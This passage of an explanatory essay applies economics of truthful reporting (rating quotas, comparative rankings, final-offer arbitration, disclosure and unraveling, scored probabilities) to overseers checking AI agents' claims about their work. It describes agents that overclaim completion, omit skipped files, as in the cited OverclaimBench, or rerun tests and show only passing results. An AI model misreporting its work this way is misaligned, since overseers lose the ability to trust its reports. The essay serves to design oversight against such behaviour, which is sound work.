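But if some tasks matter more to the agent than others, it will claim those whether or not it finished them. The overseer also has to know how many claims to allow, because an agent that improves and finishes eight tasks can still claim only three. And the tasks have to succeed or fail independently. If all ten depend on one test server, the agent finishes either all of them or none, and the quota makes it report seven finished tasks as unfinished or three unfinished tasks as finished.

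Jackson and Sonnenschein's main result assumes that each party cares only about its own private information, whereas an overseer cares about what the agent knows. They note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, but that some settings may also have equilibria far from the truth.

### The Army's top box

The American armed forces ration praise in a similar way. *Evaluating Our Evaluations* (Evans and Robinson, 2020) reports that the Navy rated most of its officers in the top 1% before it had a quota. The Army's ratings of its sergeants were also inflated. Daniel Dailey, then the Army's most senior sergeant, complained in a U.S. Army article that the reports were hard to use for promotions "when everybody is a 1".

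The U.S. Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025) lets senior raters, usually the boss's boss, give the rating "Most Qualified" to fewer than half of the officers they assess at most ranks. If a rater exceeds the limit, the Army relabels the extra rating "Highly Qualified" but still counts it against the rater's allowance. For most sergeants the limit is 24%. The count runs over a rater's whole career, so a top rating now generally means one fewer later. War on the Rocks points out that a rater may therefore have to give a middling rating to the best officer they have ever met.

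Evans and Robinson calculate how many deserving officers miss a top rating. They assume that raters recognize the top third of officers perfectly, that officers are assigned to groups of five at random, and that each group gets at most two top ratings. Among 5,000 officers, about 259 of the 1,667 who deserve a top rating then miss it each year. Larger groups help, because the number of deserving officers varies less from one group to the next. If raters save unused top ratings for the following year, groups of ten produce 56% fewer of these errors than groups of five. But enlarging a group can mean passing the rating up to someone too senior to know the officers well, a practice known as "pooling", which the Army prohibits.

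These errors can end careers. Evans (2018) reports in *Simulation-based analysis and optimization of the United States Army performance appraisal system* that in 2015 the Army promoted 17% of majors with two top ratings to lieutenant colonel and 74% of those with three. Raters therefore have a reason to give top ratings to the officers who need them most. Evans cites Kane's finding that officers in posts required for promotion often received strong ratings as a rite of passage, while those waiting for such posts received average ones. Raters kept to the quota, but their ratings partly reflected where officers were in the promotion sequence.

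The limit also applies only to the top box. Raters seldom use the lower two of the four boxes, and nothing penalizes them for overusing the second. They can still inflate ratings by choosing the second box too often, much as Harvard's instructors could give too many A-minuses under the limit on As.

### Asking which is better

An agent that would praise everything can still credibly say which of two things is better. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) explain why in *Comparative cheap talk*, where, as in Crawford and Sobel, making a claim doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

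Suppose an agent reports on two tasks with true levels of 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale where all levels are equally likely beforehand. The agent's bias is 0.5, twice the value at which ordinary cheap talk stops conveying anything. It may say only which task is further along. The overseer then estimates 2/3 for that task and 1/3 for the other, while the agent would like estimates of 1.1 for the better task and 0.8 for the other. The agent's squared losses add up to 0.41 if it ranks the tasks honestly and 0.61 if it reverses the order. Any ranking that raises the estimate for one task lowers the estimate for the other, so the agent does best to rank the better task higher. In this example, the honest order reduces its total loss by 0.2 however large the bias is.

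The overseer learns more about each task from a longer ranking. If the levels are independent, the overseer's typical error is 0.24 with two tasks, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. The overseer learns slightly more about each task from a ranking of ten than from the best cheap talk at a bias of only 0.05.

A quota is a coarse ranking, since it puts three tasks in a top group and seven in a bottom one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that coarse rankings can be credible too, even if the overseer doesn't promise to believe them. The overseer interprets "fully done" as "among the best three".

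A ranking can't convey the overall level. An agent that has finished all ten tasks and one that has barely started any can send the same list. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a stock analyst whose ranking reveals which shares will beat the others but not whether the market will rise. An overseer who wants to know the level has to find it another way, for instance by checking a few of the ranked tasks.

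Rankings also become less credible when the agent has favorites. If the agent earns twice as much for each point on the first task as on the second, and the overseer takes its ranking at face value, it will always rank the first task higher. Rankings can remain credible when the differences are small, and an overseer who knows about the favoritism can sometimes adjust the question, for example by asking whether one task is more than twice as far along as the other. A professor known to favor students in one field can still rank the students within that field credibly.

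The overseer should also decide how fine the ranking has to be. When each item faces a yes-or-no decision, the agent may prefer to report some items as tied. For example, if only the best of a professor's three students would get a job under a full ranking, the professor might gain by describing the top two as equally good. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may be why some elite schools inflate grades or hide them from employers.

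### Making an arbitrator pick one figure

Exaggeration is tempting when the reader will settle somewhere between two claims, because a higher claim then raises the result. *Final-offer arbitration* prevents this compromise by having each side name a figure and requiring the arbitrator to choose one of them unchanged.

Suppose a doctor and an insurer disagree about a bill. Neither knows what the arbitrator will consider fair, but both think it could be anything from $80 to $120, with all amounts equally likely. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to that amount. If the insurer offers $80, the doctor's prospects are as follows:

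| Doctor's demand | Chance of winning | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | $95 |
| $120 | 50% | $100 |
| $140 | 25% | $95 |
| $160 | 0% | $80 |

The doctor should ask for $120, and by the same reasoning the insurer should offer $80. These offers are at the two ends of the range the arbitrator might consider fair, and demands far outside it do badly. If the fair amount could be anything from $50 to $150, the best offers move out to $50 and $150. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) also finds that offers move apart as the parties become less certain of the arbitrator's view. It shows that the side more afraid of risk makes the more reasonable offer and is likelier to win, so a high win rate isn't proof of a good deal.

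The assumption about arbitrators has some support. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1984) asked practicing arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases, and the decisions fitted the rule that the closer offer wins. In Bazerman and Farber's *Arbitrator Decision Making*, the parties' offers influenced arbitrators who could name any figure, but these arbitrators gave the offers less weight when they were far apart. Because such arbitrators already discount extreme offers, final-offer rules bring a smaller improvement than they would if the arbitrators split the difference.

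A drawback of final-offer rules is that an arbitrator who sees through both offers still has to adopt one of them. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) compares the two systems when the arbitrator knows that both sides exaggerate and corrects for it. It finds that the parties spend less on misrepresentation under final-offer rules, but the awards are less accurate. Samuelson (1991) likewise concludes that final-offer outcomes respond only crudely to the merits of a case.

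### High offers under the No Surprises Act

Since 2022, the United States has used this method on a large scale under the No Surprises Act, which covers certain bills from doctors and hospitals outside a patient's insurance network. If the provider and the health plan can't agree on a price, an arbitrator has to choose one of their two offers, as Georgetown CHIR's *Independent Dispute Resolution Process 2024 Data* explains. The usual benchmark is the *qualifying payment amount*, the plan's median in-network rate from 2019, adjusted for inflation.

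Arbitrators have mostly chosen high offers. In the second half of 2025, they decided 1.15 million disputes and chose the provider's offer in 85% of them, according to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*. Awards for some services were routinely 10 or 20 times the benchmark. For one common type of emergency visit, BenefitsPRO (2026) reports a median winning award of $795, while commercial plans in the same markets typically paid $140. The median winning offer for surgery rose from about 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times by the end of 2024, according to Rosso and Shen (2025) in *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024*.

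The win rate alone doesn't prove that providers exaggerate or that the whole idea has failed. In the example above, suppose the insurer offers $52 instead of $80. The doctor should still ask for $120, and now wins 85% of the time because the insurer's figure is so far off. The press release *Big Surprise for The No Surprises Act* makes this argument about the real cases, saying that plans tie their offers to benchmarks that are often below what they pay in-network doctors.

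Providers also choose which cases to bring, so they can leave out weak ones. Health plans started only 131 of the 1.19 million disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Becker's *Providers won 88% of No Surprises IDR determinations in early 2025*.

Neither point easily explains why winning surgical offers rose from 3 to 13 times the benchmark in two years. The mix of cases may have changed, but providers probably also learned how much arbitrators would accept. The risk of losing everything restrains a claim only if the arbitrator has a firm idea of the right figure and the other side offers a plausible one.

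An overseer would need a rival figure too, perhaps from a second agent that earns more when the accepted figure is lower. Suppose a coding agent claims that a job is 90% done, the reviewer says 60%, and the overseer's own quick look suggests 70%. The overseer has to accept 60%, the figure closer to 70%, so the coding agent would have done better to claim 75%. But if the reviewer says 20% every time, the coding agent can safely claim 100%, because 100% is closer to 70% than 20% is. Two agents that both gain from a high figure wouldn't restrain each other.

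### When silence counts against the agent

An overseer could instead ignore ratings and look only at evidence. Kartik traces this line of theory to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who studied agents that can withhold information but can't lie about it.

Suppose an agent has finished between 0 and 10 parts of a job, all equally likely, and can prove the number by handing over the finished parts. It wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If every agent stayed silent, the overseer would estimate 5, so agents with 6 or more would show their work. Silence would then mean 5 or fewer, for an average of 2.5, so agents with 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average among silent agents would fall to 1, so an agent with 2 would show its work, and then to 0.5, so an agent with 1 would do the same. Only an agent with 0 would have nothing to gain by proving its number.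 Economists call this *unraveling*.

Unlike cheap talk, this kind of disclosure works however much the agent wants to look good. It relies on that wish, since each agent discloses to avoid being grouped with those below it. The overseer has no inflation to discount, because an agent can't hand over more finished parts than it has.

The argument fails if silence can have an innocent explanation. Suppose half of all agents have no way to prove their level, and levels are evenly spread from 0 to 1. Agents that could prove a level below about 0.41 then stay silent, and the overseer can't distinguish them from agents without proof. The overseer therefore estimates about 0.41 for every silent agent, which is too low for most of those without proof and too high for all of those withholding it.

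The overseer also has to know what the agent could have shown. Some agents in OverclaimBench never mentioned the files they had skipped. Only a reader who knew the full list of files could notice the omission and count it against the agent.

If agents can fake evidence, the difficulty of faking it discourages lying, but they can still inflate the evidence like any other claim. Selected evidence is harder to spot than faked evidence because each piece is real. Suppose a repair has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound repair always passes a test, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. If the agent runs the test once and the repair passes, the chance that it is sound rises to 83%. But an agent that runs the test ten times and shows only the best result can show a pass 89% of the time even when the repair is bad. If the overseer knows this, the same pass raises the chance to only 53%. An overseer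 can prevent this selection by choosing the test and the number of runs in advance, or by having the tool record every run.

### Proof, probability or no claim

A rule that admitted only proven statements would exclude many useful ones. The rule could instead require the agent to back each claim with either a proof or a probability that the overseer will score later, and to leave out any claim that has neither. "All 212 tests pass" would need the output of the test run. "The repair will survive heavy traffic" would need a probability. The agent would have to drop "the design is excellent" unless it could restate it as a claim that could turn out to be false.

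The rewards have to favor proof where it is available, or agents will state a probability to avoid the work of proving the claim. Suppose a proven claim earns 1 point. An unproven claim earns 1 point if it turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and either way loses the Brier penalty for the stated probability and a fixed 0.2 points. An agent that is certain of a claim earns 1 by proving it and 0.8 by stating 100%, so it supplies the proof if the effort is less of a burden than losing 0.2 points. An agent that is 90% sure and has no proof expects 0.9² − 0.2 = 0.61. An agent that is less than about 45% sure expects to lose points, so it does better to make no claim. The fixed deduction doesn't depend on the stated probability, so agents that state one still do best to state it honestly.

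An agent could pad a report in this format, collecting points for hundreds of trivial claims such as "I opened the first file". The overseer can prevent this by setting the questions beforehand, which also makes every omission visible. But it then has to decide how to treat omissions. If it rejects work whenever the agent leaves a question blank, an agent that is 30% sure has a reason to claim more confidence than it has. If omissions have no consequences, agents will leave out whatever went badly. A reasonable compromise is for the overseer to check for itself anything the agent leaves blank.

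### One agent, one report

Requiring evidence suits a lone agent with a single task, because it needs neither a rival nor a series of reports. Scoring a reported probability does too, if the overseer eventually learns the outcome. Final-offer rules need a second party with opposed interests. A second copy of the same AI model can be that party only if its own reward gives it a reason to disagree.

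Quotas and rankings need several comparable items, but one large task can often supply them. An overseer could ask an agent that has reviewed 200 files to name the 20 it examined least carefully. The agent can't praise its work on all 200, and if it cares equally about how each file's review looks, it has no reason to name the wrong ones. An agent that read almost nothing would also name 20, so the overseer can use the answer to decide which files to check first but needs the log to find out how many were read.
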